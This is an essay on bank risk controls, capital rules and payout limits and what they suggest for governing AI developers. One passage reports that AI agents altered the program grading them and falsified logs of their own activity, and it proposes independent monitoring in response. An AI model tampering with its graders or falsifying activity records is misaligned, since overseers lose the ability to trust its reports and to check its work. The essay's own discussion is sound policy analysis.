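The bank also disregarded other warnings. In February, another model estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion over an extremely bad year. Peter Weiland, the office's senior market risk official, dismissed the figure as "garbage." By April, the portfolio had exceeded a limit on its sensitivity to credit markets by more than 1,000 percent. The subcommittee found that staff generally criticized the measurements when limits were breached, and that managers often ended a breach by raising the limit. The bank's federal supervisor received reports of the breaches but did not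 investigate them.

An AI developer could do the same things with a capability test. Suppose its framework requires a pause when a model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability, and a new model scores 65. The developer could raise the threshold to 70, or it could decide that the test exaggerates the danger and adopt another on which the model scores 33. Outsiders could see a changed threshold in the published framework, but a changed test is harder to criticize, because tests do go out of date and few people outside the company can judge the replacement. A rule against amending the framework would not stop the developer from changing the test.

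As a precaution, JPMorgan could have run its old and new risk models side by side for three months and followed whichever showed more risk. It could also have banned any change of model during a breach. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something similar for reviews of AI models: an outside supervisor would keep the raw logs and publish every change to its counting method.

### Risk committees and chief risk officers

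JPMorgan already had a chief risk officer, independent model reviewers and a board committee for risk. But its Chief Investment Office had no chief risk officer of its own until early 2012, when it appointed Irvin Goldman, who had little experience in risk management. Risk managers who work with traders every day and want to keep their jobs may find it easier to question a model than to stop a profitable business.

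Later rules make it harder for a chief executive to silence the chief risk officer. Since 2014, the Federal Reserve's Regulation YY has required large banks to have a risk committee on the board, with an independent chair and at least one member who has managed risk at a large, complex company. The chief risk officer must report to both the committee and the chief executive. In the European Union, a bank cannot remove its head of risk without approval from the part of the board that supervises management.

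There is some evidence that stronger risk functions reduce losses. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli scored large US bank holding companies on the strength of their risk functions. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer who was a senior executive, if that officer's pay was high relative to the chief executive's, and if its board's risk committee was active and experienced. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, a lower risk of extreme losses, and better profits and share returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score also predicted a lower risk of extreme losses the following year.

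Whom the risk officer reports to also seems to matter. In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that shareholders lost less during the crisis at banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board than at banks where the officer reported to the chief executive.

Both results could partly reflect existing caution, since a careful board is more likely to hire a powerful risk officer and to avoid bad loans. Neither study shows that adding a committee would make a reckless bank safe. Credit Suisse had a chief risk officer and a risk committee in 2021, when it lost about $5.5 billion on a single client, the investment firm Archegos. The law firm Paul, Weiss, which investigated for the bank's board, found large and persistent breaches of limits that staff had failed to escalate.

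Fan and Nguyen would extend the committee part of this system to AI start-ups by legally requiring a safety committee with three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. They model it on the committees that oversee audits, executive pay and director nominations at listed US companies. The committee would consult experts inside and outside the company, recommend a compliance framework to the board and require periodic audits. Fan and Nguyen accept that this would cost young companies money they would rather spend on models, but argue that safety is important enough to justify the cost.

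A board with three safety experts would probably ask better questions about a test result than one with none. But Fan and Nguyen's committee would be much weaker than an audit committee. Audit committees at listed companies hire the outside auditor and approve its work in advance, whereas this committee would only make recommendations to the full board. Fan and Nguyen don't mention any power to stop a training run or a release, which OpenAI's safety committee already has. If investors elect most of the directors, the full board can reject the experts' advice or replace them at the next election.

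Independent members would also be hard to find, because many AI safety experts have worked for a developer and may still hold its shares. Fan and Nguyen suggest publishing a list of willing candidates on the National Venture Capital Association's website. That would be convenient for start-ups, but the association represents the investors whose pressure the committee is supposed to resist.

The law could fix these weaknesses by letting the committee hire evaluators itself, requiring its consent before a release above a set capability level, and preventing the company from removing a member without the other members' agreement. Investors would object more strongly to a committee with these powers than to an advisory one.

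### One accountable person for each risk

After the financial crisis, British regulators struggled to punish senior bankers because committees had made many of the important decisions. The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, requires a bank to name the person responsible for each important area. Regulators must approve senior managers before they start, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

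The government planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped the requirement before the regime began, so regulators have to prove that a manager acted unreasonably. A separate criminal offense, for a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail, carries up to seven years in prison, though no banker has been imprisoned for it.

Regulators have rarely announced penalties under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that raised concerns about a colleague. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that a supplier was ready for the bank's move to a new computer system. When TSB moved its customers to the system in April 2018, many were locked out of their accounts.

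The TSB case resembles a model release more closely than a trading loss does. TSB had to decide whether a complicated system was ready to launch, relied on assurances from the people who built it, and got it wrong. Regulators could hold one person to account because that person was formally responsible for the relationship with the supplier. But they took five years to do so, and the person's fine was small next to TSB's own penalty of more than £48 million.

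The small number of sanctions could mean that the regime deters misconduct. About 95 percent of the senior managers surveyed for an official evaluation in 2020 said it had improved behavior. They are hardly neutral, but their answer is plausible, because a manager whose name is on a document has a good reason to keep records and ask questions. However, such care is difficult to distinguish from paperwork that protects only the manager.

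In July 2025 the Treasury proposed to halve the burden that the senior managers regime places on firms, partly by requiring regulators to approve fewer appointments in advance. Named responsibility would remain. Switzerland has moved in the other direction since Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the Swiss supervisor had broad powers over the bank but never used the strongest of them. The supervisor has since asked for a similar regime.

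Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI developers name an owner for every important decision about a model. Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. It would add the outcome later. The record would cover choices made long before release, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. If the owner overruled a warning, the owner's name would appear next to it. The public would see a summary, but the challengers' names would stay confidential so that junior staff could object safely.

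JPMorgan's emails already recorded much of this in 2012, including who asked for the higher limit and who approved it, and the Senate's investigators easily found the names. A better record would have helped only if the people involved had also faced a challenger with no stake in the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues require such a challenger, whose pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going ahead. They also want a review after any serious failure, and warn that "the name is decoration" without consequences.

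Unlike British bank rules, the proposal also requires a company to disclose if it has never used its power to stop a model or tested that power in front of an independent observer. A test could work like a fire drill. An evaluator would report a staged result above the threshold without warning, the named person would order a halt, and the observer would time how long it took for every training job to stop. The test could reveal problems that a framework document would not, such as an order that goes unread for nine hours or an engineer who asks the chief executive whether to obey it.

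Counting stops would be misleading, because many stops could mean either good supervision or careless earlier work. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count the decisions that changed after a challenge. They also worry that heavy personal liability would push people toward the decisions that are easiest to defend, like a surgeon who protects his record by turning away the sickest patients. They would therefore have reviewers judge how someone made the decision, much as regulators under the British regime consider whether a manager took reasonable steps.

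For now they only ask companies to publish these records voluntarily, so a developer would still choose its own decision owners and could replace them. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they stand to gain if companies adopt it.

### Pay that a bank can take back

A trader who receives a cash bonus in January keeps it even if the trade that earned it collapses in June. Banks reduce this problem with deferral, which pays part of a bonus years later, and clawback, which recovers money already paid. After the London Whale losses, JPMorgan recovered or canceled more than $100 million of pay from the people involved. Its board also halved chief executive Jamie Dimon's pay for 2012, to $11.5 million. But the bank imposed these penalties only after the losses, which the traders had not expected.

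In October 2025, British regulators loosened the rules on bankers' pay by cutting the minimum wait for the last of a senior manager's deferred bonus from seven years to four. Banks must still be able to claw back bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them, as they have since 2015. A four-year wait would have been long enough at JPMorgan, where the loss appeared within months, but too short at TSB, where the penalty for Abarca came five years after the failure. TSB could still have clawed back his bonus.

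In 2023 regulators also removed a cap that had limited bonuses to twice a banker's salary. This may have helped more than it hurt, because banks had responded to the cap by raising salaries, which, unlike bonuses, they cannot take back.

Now that Anthropic has a US listing, it must have a clawback policy too, but the rule covers only pay that executives received because of an accounting error. It does not apply to shares that vest only because someone stayed at the company. An executive who released a model in breach of the company's safety policy would keep those shares unless Anthropic had written a stricter rule.

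A stricter rule could cancel unvested shares if the board finds that an executive ignored a threshold. But the people who decide whether to apply the rule may have approved the release themselves. Deferring pay also works only if the company still exists when the harm appears.

### What bank rules leave unanswered

Bank rules are meant to keep risk managers' pay separate from the profits of the traders they supervise. They still let banks pay risk managers partly in the bank's own shares, because one desk has little effect on the share price of a large bank. Suppose breaking a limit would earn a desk $50 million at a bank that makes $20 billion a year. If the share price rose in proportion, a risk manager with $200,000 in shares would gain $500.

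A frontier developer depends on a handful of models, so its safety staff cannot avoid this conflict by working in a separate department. A safety researcher with $5 million in shares would gain $250,000 from a release that raised the company's value by 5 percent. The researcher may well recommend a delay anyway, but no bank rule covers a risk officer whose wealth depends so heavily on a single approval.

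The experience of banks weakens one argument for paying AI researchers in shares, which is that they too would lose a fortune if an accident ruined the company. Bankers had the same incentive before 2008. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders', and some evidence that they did worse. Many of those executives lost large sums on shares they could have sold earlier, which suggests that they had not seen the danger.

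A developer could instead pay its safety reviewers in cash, or in a fund that holds shares across the whole economy. Giving 500 people an extra $1 million a year would cost Anthropic less than three days of revenue at its third-quarter pace. It would be harder to persuade people to give up shares that had made their colleagues rich, and reviewers who joined early would need to sell the shares they already own.

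Banks can also catch a bad risk measurement by comparing it with actual losses, a check that AI developers lack. At 95 percent confidence, losses should exceed VaR on about 12 of the 250 trading days in a year. If they exceed it on 30, the model is almost certainly wrong. An AI developer releases only a few frontier models a year, and the loss it most needs to predict has never happened. It could use a test for years without finding out that the test badly understates its models' abilities.

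The model may also interfere with the test. Banks do not let traders settle their own trades, because a trader with access to the records can hide a loss. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents altered the program that graded them and falsified the logs of their own activity. They propose that only a separate monitoring system write the record of what an agent did.

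## Capital requirements and how they bind banks

JPMorgan could raise its internal risk limits because it had written them. It cannot loosen its capital requirement, because regulators set the share of risk-weighted assets that it must fund with shareholders' money. A bank can lend this money like any other. When loans go bad, shareholders take the first losses, because the bank has to repay its depositors and lenders but not its shareholders.

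### Why shareholders want less capital

Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and earns a profit of 1.2. If shareholders have put in 5 and the bank has borrowed the other 95, the profit is a 24 percent return on their equity. If they have put in 10, the same profit is a 12 percent return. The bank would also borrow 5 less, which at an interest rate of 4 percent would save 0.2 and raise the return to 14 percent, still far below 24.

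A thin layer of capital magnifies losses too, but only until the capital runs out. The table leaves out the interest saving.

| Result for the year | Shareholders have put in 5 | Shareholders have put in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of 1.2 | They gain 24% | They gain 12% |
| Loss of 3 | They lose 60% | They lose 30% |
| Loss of 6 | They lose everything, and others lose 1 | They lose 60%, and others lose nothing |

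A lender who might have to bear that last loss of 1 would normally charge the first bank more interest. Depositors have little reason to, because the government insures most of them. So the shareholders keep the higher return in good years, while the insurance fund covers part of the loss in a terrible one. Managers often prefer less capital too, because many banks have tied bonuses to return on equity, which rises when capital falls even if the business has not improved.

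*The Leverage Ratchet Effect* (Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues, 2018) explains why shareholders may resist more capital even when it would make the bank as a whole more valuable. If a bank sells new shares and uses the money to repay some of its debt, the remaining debt becomes safer, which benefits the holders of that debt at the shareholders' expense.

### Whether capital is expensive

Everyone who might have to cover a bank's losses wants it to have more capital. Its borrowers and neighbors do too, because they suffer if it fails in a recession and stops lending. Banks reply that equity is expensive because shareholders expect a much higher return than depositors do, so a bank with more equity would have to charge more for loans.

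Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues reject this reply in *Fallacies, Irrelevant Facts, and Myths in the Discussion of Capital Regulation* (2013) because it assumes that shareholders would demand the same return however much equity the bank had. Part of that return pays them for risk, and each share becomes less risky as equity grows, so Admati and colleagues conclude that the required return must fall. Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig, two of the four economists, made the same case to general readers in *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013).

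In a simple version, the bank with equity of 5 pays its lenders 4 percent and its shareholders expect 12 percent. Its debt of 95 costs 3.8 and its equity costs 0.6, for a total of 4.4. If the bank doubled its equity to 10, cut its debt to 90, and shareholders still expected 12 percent, the total would rise to 4.8, and borrowers might have to pay the difference. But shareholders would bear half as much risk per dollar. If the extra return they demand over lenders also halved, from 8 points to 4, they would accept 8 percent. The debt would then cost 3.6 and the equity 0.8, so the total would still be 4.4.

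Holding more equity does cost real banks money, because interest is tax-deductible and dividends are not, and because a bank with less debt benefits less from government guarantees. Admati and colleagues call these private costs. If a bank pays $1 billion more in tax, that money moves from its shareholders to the public.

The theory may work less neatly in practice. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* praises the paper but doubts that funding costs adjust in this way. The move to higher capital can also hurt borrowers, because a bank can raise its capital ratio by lending less. Gropp, Mosk and colleagues found in *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (2019) that when European regulators required some banks to reach a higher ratio in 2011, those banks cut lending instead of raising equity. Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring a set dollar amount of capital, as the United States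 did in 2009, because a bank cannot meet that requirement by lending less.

### How the ratio works

The formula is

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets by multiplying the value of each asset by a percentage that reflects how risky regulators consider it. Under the simpler US rules, Treasury bonds have a weight of 0 percent, most home mortgages 50 percent, and ordinary business loans 100 percent. A bank with $100 billion of each has $300 billion in assets but $150 billion in risk-weighted assets.

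The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the major economies, sets the international minimums. The strictest form of capital, common equity tier 1 (CET1), consists mainly of ordinary shares and profits the bank has kept. Banks must hold CET1 equal to at least 4.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, plus another 2.5 percent as a conservation buffer. The bank in the example needs $6.75 billion to meet the minimum and a total of $10.5 billion to fill the buffer as well. That $10.5 billion of shareholders' money would fund only 3.5 percent of its total assets.

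Regulators in each country can require more capital. Large US banks must hold a buffer whose size depends on their results in an annual stress test, in which the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, estimates their losses in an imaginary recession. The eight US banks that regulators class as important to the global financial system must also hold extra capital, called a surcharge. Banks must also meet a minimum leverage ratio, which compares capital with assets that are not weighted by risk.

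### The automatic payout limit

A bank may draw on its conservation buffer, but it then has to keep more of its earnings. The Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum* gives the percentages it must keep, and the last column applies them to a bank that earns $10 billion.

| CET1 ratio | Share of earnings the bank must keep | Most it can pay out of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% to 5.125% | 100% | Nothing |
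| Above 5.125% to 5.75% | 80% | $2 billion |
| Above 5.75% to 6.375% | 60% | $4 billion |
| Above 6.375% to 7% | 40% | $6 billion |
| Above 7% | 0% | No limit under this rule |

A bank with a capital ratio of 5.4 percent must keep 80 percent of its earnings, so if it earns $10 billion, it can pay out at most $2 billion. The limit covers dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses together. If the bank wants to pay out $3 billion, it must first raise the extra $1 billion from private investors.

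The bank calculates its ratio and looks up the limit that applies, so supervisors don't have to decide that it has been reckless and directors don't have to defy the shareholders. US rules also prevent the bank from choosing the most favorable ratio. According to the rule text on eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, a bank without a stress-test buffer compares several capital ratios with their minimums at the end of the previous quarter and must use the smallest margin.

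The limit works well against investor pressure because its cost falls on the people who create the pressure. An investor who urges a bank to run down its buffer risks a smaller dividend, and managers who agree risk their own bonuses. Investors react well before a bank reaches the limit. In February 2016, Deutsche Bank's shares and riskiest bonds fell sharply, partly because investors feared that similar European rules would stop it from paying interest on those bonds. The bank later made the payments.

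Banks are supposed to use the buffer in a downturn to keep lending, so the Basel Committee did not want it to become a new minimum. Most banks, however, keep their capital well above it, and during the pandemic many were reluctant to use it even when supervisors encouraged them to. The payout limit may therefore bind banks more tightly than its designers intended.

### Prompt corrective action

In the 1980s, US regulators let hundreds of insolvent savings and loan associations stay open in the hope that they would recover. The cleanup cost taxpayers about $124 billion. In 1991 Congress responded with prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to take specified steps as an insured bank's capital falls.

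| Category | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Undercapitalized | CET1 below 4.5%, or another ratio below its minimum | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, usually within 45 days, and needs approval for acquisitions and new branches. The law restricts its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | CET1 below 3%, or another ratio below a similar level | The regulator must act further, for example by ordering a share sale or a merger, or by replacing managers. Senior executives need its approval for bonuses and raises |
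| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | The regulator must generally put the bank into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days, though it can choose another course if it documents why that would work better |

In receivership, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation sells or winds down the bank, and shareholders usually lose everything. The law is meant to close a bank while it still has some capital, so that the insurance fund loses little.

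In 2007, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed a sample of cases and found that regulators had generally taken the steps the law required. But the financial crisis showed that the steps begin too late. In *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011), the GAO found that failed banks that had gone through the process cost the insurance fund about as much, relative to their size, as those that had not. Capital falls only once a bank admits its losses, and a troubled bank has a strong incentive to delay. Washington Mutual still counted as well capitalized when regulators closed it in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in US history.

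A regulator helped IndyMac, a California mortgage lender, meet a capital threshold by changing what counted toward its ratio. In May 2008 the bank received $18 million from its parent company. A senior official at the Office of Thrift Supervision let it record the money as if it had arrived before the end of March, according to the Treasury Department's inspector general. This kept IndyMac in the top capital category, so it could go on taking deposits through brokers without special permission. The backdating delayed that restriction only briefly and may have changed little. IndyMac failed in July and cost the deposit insurance fund more than $10 billion.

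### The cap on Wells Fargo

The Federal Reserve imposed an unusually simple limit on Wells Fargo in February 2018, barring it from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and risk controls. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorized, and the bank had charged some borrowers for car insurance they did not need.

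Earlier penalties had barely affected Wells Fargo's shareholders. In 2016 the bank paid $185 million over the false accounts, about three days of profit. On the first trading day after the Fed announced the cap, the bank's shares fell by 9 percent, losing about $29 billion of market value. The US market fell by about 4 percent that day, so the cap probably explains a little more than half of the loss.

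The cap cost Wells Fargo more the longer it lasted. By March 2025, Bank of America's assets had grown by about 47 percent since the end of 2017, and JPMorgan's by more than 70 percent. If Wells Fargo had kept pace with Bank of America, it would have had about $900 billion more in assets, which would have earned about $9 billion a year at a 1 percent return. This is a rough estimate, because a bank recovering from a scandal might have grown more slowly anyway.

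To end the cap, Wells Fargo had to write plans that the Fed accepted, put them into practice and pass an independent review. Under the original order, that review was expected by September 2018. The bank went through two more chief executives and several rejected or unfinished plans before the Fed lifted the cap on June 3, 2025. The Fed made one exception, in April 2020, when it stopped counting emergency pandemic loans to small businesses toward the cap but required Wells Fargo to give up the fees it earned on them.

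The cap lasted partly because it stayed in place by default. Fed chair Jerome Powell had promised in 2018 that the Board of Governors would vote on any decision to lift it, so officials could not end it quietly. Senator Elizabeth Warren and others publicly opposed lifting it early, and no governor would have wanted to lift it shortly before another scandal at the bank.

The Fed also measured Wells Fargo's total assets without risk weights, so the bank could not make room under the limit by arguing that its loans were safer than they looked. A new capital rule usually hurts all the large banks at once, but this cap helped Wells Fargo's rivals, so they had no reason to lobby for its removal.

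### Dividends during the financial crisis

Before the payout limit existed, the Fed relied on guidance. In a 1985 policy statement, it told banks not to pay dividends that their earnings did not cover. Citigroup earned $3.6 billion in 2007 but paid out about $10.7 billion in dividends, and it later needed $45 billion from the government.

Other large banks also kept paying dividends as their losses grew. In *Dividend Policy and Capital Retention* (2010), Eric Rosengren, then president of the Boston Fed, calculated that the 19 largest US bank holding companies would have kept almost $80 billion if they had stopped their dividends when the crisis began. They had about $7.8 trillion in risk-weighted assets at the end of 2008, so the money would have raised their average capital ratio by about one percentage point.

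Banks felt pressure to keep paying dividends even without threats from shareholders, because investors tend to read a dividend cut as a sign of trouble. The first bank to cut risked a falling share price and nervous lenders. Supervisors could have removed this stigma by stopping payouts at every large bank, but they were also afraid of causing alarm.

In June 2020, the Fed limited payouts at all the large banks together, banning most buybacks and tying dividends to recent profits. Wells Fargo had to cut its quarterly dividend from 51 cents a share to 10. No large bank failed, though huge government support for the economy probably mattered much more than the payout limits.

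### Risk weights from banks' own models

Banks can also raise their capital ratio by reporting less risk. Basel II, a 2004 international agreement, let large banks use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers were to default. The banks had argued, correctly, that fixed weights were crude, because a loan to a struggling retailer and a loan to Microsoft counted as equally risky.

A bank with $36 billion of capital and $1 trillion of loans at an average risk weight of 60 percent has a capital ratio of 6 percent, so it must keep 60 percent of its earnings. If a new model lowers the average weight to 50 percent, the ratio rises to 7.2 percent and the payout limit disappears, even though the bank's loans and capital haven't changed. JPMorgan's traders similarly ended a breach of their internal limit during the London Whale affair by adopting a new risk model.

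In *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (2014), Mariathasan and Merrouche studied 115 banks and found that reported risk fell once regulators had approved the banks' own risk models, particularly at banks with little capital. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Behn, Haselmann and Vig compared German banks' risk estimates with how the loans performed. They concluded that banks had systematically underreported risk, especially those that stood to gain most from doing so. This suggests that reported risk did not fall simply because the loans were safer than the old weights implied.

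The Basel Committee tested the models in 2013 by asking 32 large banks to assess the same hypothetical borrowers. If a bank's real capital ratio was 10 percent, its choice of model could move the reported ratio by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction, which is large compared with a buffer of 2.5 points. Most banks were within 1 point of the middle.

In 2017 the Committee responded with an output floor. A bank may still use its models, but its risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 percent of the figure the standard weights give. A bank would gain nothing by making its models more optimistic beyond that point.

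### Silicon Valley Bank

In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), asked the US Senate to apply the strictest rules to fewer banks. The rules then applied to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and SVB had about $40 billion and was growing quickly. Many other midsize banks wanted the same change. In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion, with votes from both parties, and let the Fed decide which rules to keep for banks above $100 billion. The Fed relaxed many of them the following year.

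Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets by the end of 2022. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion after the bank announced a loss and a plan to sell shares. They tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank.

SVB's official capital ratio was about 12 percent, far above its requirement. The Fed's looser rules let a bank of its size ignore paper losses on bonds it might sell. Counting those losses would have lowered the ratio by about 1.7 percentage points, to a little over 10 percent, which was still comfortable. SVB had a much larger paper loss, about $15 billion, on bonds it said it would hold to maturity. That loss was almost equal to its entire equity, but even the strictest capital rules did not count it.

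Looser capital rules alone do not explain Silicon Valley Bank's failure. In its April 2023 review, the Fed also blamed bad management, slow supervisors and weaker liquidity rules. It estimated that the bank would already have been short of easily sold assets in December 2022 under the pre-2019 rules. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, disagrees with much of the criticism that followed. According to Law360's *Fed's Bowman Says Regulators Must Focus On Material Risks*, she told international regulators in 2026 that flawed assessments of the collapse had led them into less valuable work.

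### The Basel endgame

The final part of the post-crisis reforms, which US banks call the Basel endgame, was supposed to make capital requirements depend less on banks' own models. In July 2023, four months after SVB failed, US regulators proposed a version that would have raised CET1 requirements by 16 percent across the affected bank holding companies. The largest banks would have faced an increase of about 19 percent, according to *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks* (Roland, 2026).

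Banks fought the proposal through comment letters, members of Congress and television advertisements, and their trade groups prepared to sue. They argued that the proposal would make mortgages and small business loans more expensive. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, announced a weaker plan that would raise capital requirements for the largest banks by 9 percent. Regulators never formally issued it. After Donald Trump won the presidential election that November, Barr gave up his supervision post to avoid a legal fight over whether the president could remove him. He remained a governor, and Trump chose Bowman as the new vice chair for supervision.

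On March 19, 2026, regulators proposed a package that would lower capital requirements overall. Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026), in *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, estimate that for the largest banks, the Basel changes would raise CET1 requirements by 1.4 percent and a smaller surcharge would lower them by 3.8 percent. Including changes to the stress test, requirements would fall by 4.8 percent in total.

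These percentages describe changes in the requirement, not in the capital ratio. For a bank that must have capital equal to 11 percent of its risk-weighted assets, the three versions would have had roughly these effects:

| Version | Change in CET1 requirement | Equivalent requirement for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal of July 2023 | +16% | 12.8% |
| Plan of September 2024 | +9% | 12.0% |
| Package of March 2026, with stress test changes | −4.8% | 10.5% |

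The estimates cover slightly different groups of banks. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports the first two and notes that they come from separate proposals. Still, the bank in the example would have gone from an expected increase of 1.8 percentage points to a decrease of 0.5.

Bowman defends the package by arguing that the Basel rules and the stress test partly overlap, making banks hold capital twice for the same risk. In a statement from the Federal Reserve (2026), she said that regulators had looked for such overlaps so that the combined requirements would not be "overly punitive." Aiken and colleagues add that large banks have more than doubled their capital since the crisis, and that high requirements may have pushed mortgage lending toward nonbank companies. If so, the rules moved some of the risk to companies where regulators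 see less of it. The package would also stop banks from using their own models for the risk that borrowers default, and would require midsize banks to count the kind of paper losses that SVB could ignore.

Barr voted against all three proposals. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, Barr (2026) counts more than 20 important places where the US version is weaker than the international standard. For trading risk, the proposal drops the output floor and makes the standard calculation a cap. If a bank's model puts its capital need at $6 billion and the standard calculation puts it at $10 billion, the bank would need at least $7.25 billion with the floor but only $6 billion under the US proposal. If the model instead gives $12 billion, the bank would need only $10 billion under the proposal.

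Barr also objects to the cumulative effect. The Fed had already loosened the leverage ratio for the largest banks in November 2025. He calculates that this change and the 2026 package would together lower their tier 1 requirements (CET1 plus a few similar instruments) by 6 percent, or $60 billion. *Feds' Capital Revamp Has A Dodd-Frank Problem, Critics Say* (Hill, 2026) reports that big banks were broadly pleased with the package and that critics doubted its legality.

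Banks asked for more anyway as the public consultation closed in June, according to Reuters' *U.S. banks to make final push on capital rule changes* (2026). One request concerns credit lines that a bank can cancel at any time, such as the unused part of a credit card limit. Banks need no capital for these today, but the proposal would make them count 10 percent of the unused amount. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) explains that banks consider this unnecessary because they could cancel the lines, while regulators doubt that all banks would do so in a crisis. On $100 billion of unused lines, the bank in the example would need about $1.1 billion of capital if the usual 100 percent weight applied.

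The largest banks disagreed about part of the surcharge formula. The surcharge depends partly on how much a bank relies on short-term borrowing from other financial firms, which can disappear in a panic. Regulators currently divide that borrowing by risk-weighted assets, which makes a bank with many loans look less dependent on it. The proposal removes the division. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported this change, while JPMorgan and Bank of America objected. Each bank could present its position as an argument about how to measure risk properly.

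In September the nonprofit Better Markets sued the Fed, alleging that Bowman had broken the law by discussing the open proposals privately with banks. The complaint cites a news report that she told bank leaders to support the plans and stop asking for exceptions (Price and Schroeder 2026, *Washington nonprofit Better Markets sues Federal Reserve over capital rule overhaul*). In November the Fed asked the court to dismiss the suit as premature because the rules were not final (Perera 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*).

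The Fed finished the stress test changes on September 30. According to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, the Fed expects them to make requirements much steadier from year to year without materially changing the total. But in March, Fed staff had expected the changes to produce half of the 4.8 percent decrease. Barr dissented again. On December 1, Bowman told Congress that she expected the Fed to vote on the final Basel rules by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*).

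### Where the pressure goes

Bank shareholders have rarely tried to make a bank break its capital rule, because the payout limit would take away their dividends and they could lose the whole bank in a serious shortfall. They and their managers gain more by getting regulators to change the rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements*, regulators can lower the required ratio or change how banks calculate risk-weighted assets. The second attracts less attention. A cut in the minimum from 7 percent to 6 is easy to explain in a headline, but very few voters will notice a new treatment of unused credit lines.

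The pressure therefore falls on whoever defines risk. At a bank that uses its own models, that can be a few specialists and the supervisors who approve their work. For the whole industry, it is Congress and the Fed. Many of the arguments banks make to them are reasonable, and some of the rules were clumsy. But banks can afford to look for every rule that overstates risk, and they have no financial reason to look for rules that understate it. Taxpayers would gain if those rules were corrected, but each would gain so little that few people make a career of asking for this.

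Regulators also have to notice when a bank's numbers are wrong, because a payout limit can work automatically only after someone has checked the ratio that triggers it. Barr reports that the Fed has cut its supervisory staff by more than 30 percent.

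## Capital-style constraints for AI developers

Capital protects a bank by covering losses and, when it runs low, by requiring the bank to limit its payouts. Proposals for AI developers usually borrow only one of these protections. Some would make developers set money aside for harm their models might cause. Others would instead tighten a model's safeguards automatically as its measured risk rises. A reserve is simpler to put into law, but it would have little effect on a developer as rich as Anthropic. Automatic safeguards could change what a developer does if someone can measure the risk well enough to trigger them.

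### Reserves that rise with risk

In July 2026 a former investment bank trader sketched a reserve rule for AI developers. Each developer would set aside a share of its token revenue, the money customers pay for the text its models read and write. The share would depend on a model's capability, its safety test results, and how much of its output can be verified by formal proof. The table applies the trader's rates to Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*, 2026) and treats all of it as token revenue.

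| Type of model | Reserve rate | Reserve on one quarter's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized, with proofs for more than 80% of its output | 1–3% | $0.17–0.51 billion |
| General frontier model that has passed standard and outside tests | 5–10% | $0.85–1.7 billion |
| Highly capable model whose reasoning nobody can verify | 20–35% or more | $3.4–5.9 billion |

The rates are one person's illustration, not an estimate of likely losses. The trader hopes that developers would make their models easier to verify in order to free up money, and that investors would mark down the shares of developers that did not.

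A developer would have to leave this reserve untouched, whereas a bank can lend its capital. A rule copied directly from banking would instead require developers to get more of their funding from shareholders. That would change little at Anthropic, because much of the $141.1 billion it had raised by June 2026 was in shares and notes that convert into shares.

Anthropic could easily afford the reserve. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s Cash Pile Tops Amazon And Nvidia Combined After Record IPO* puts its cash and short-term investments at $237.2 billion after the listing. The extra shares sold to the banks brought the total to almost $250 billion before fees, and the largest reserve in the table, $5.9 billion, would take about 2.4 percent of that. Anthropic would still own the money and could keep it in Treasury bills. If investing it in the business would have earned 10 percentage points more,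 the reserve would cost Anthropic about $590 million a year, or roughly three days of revenue.

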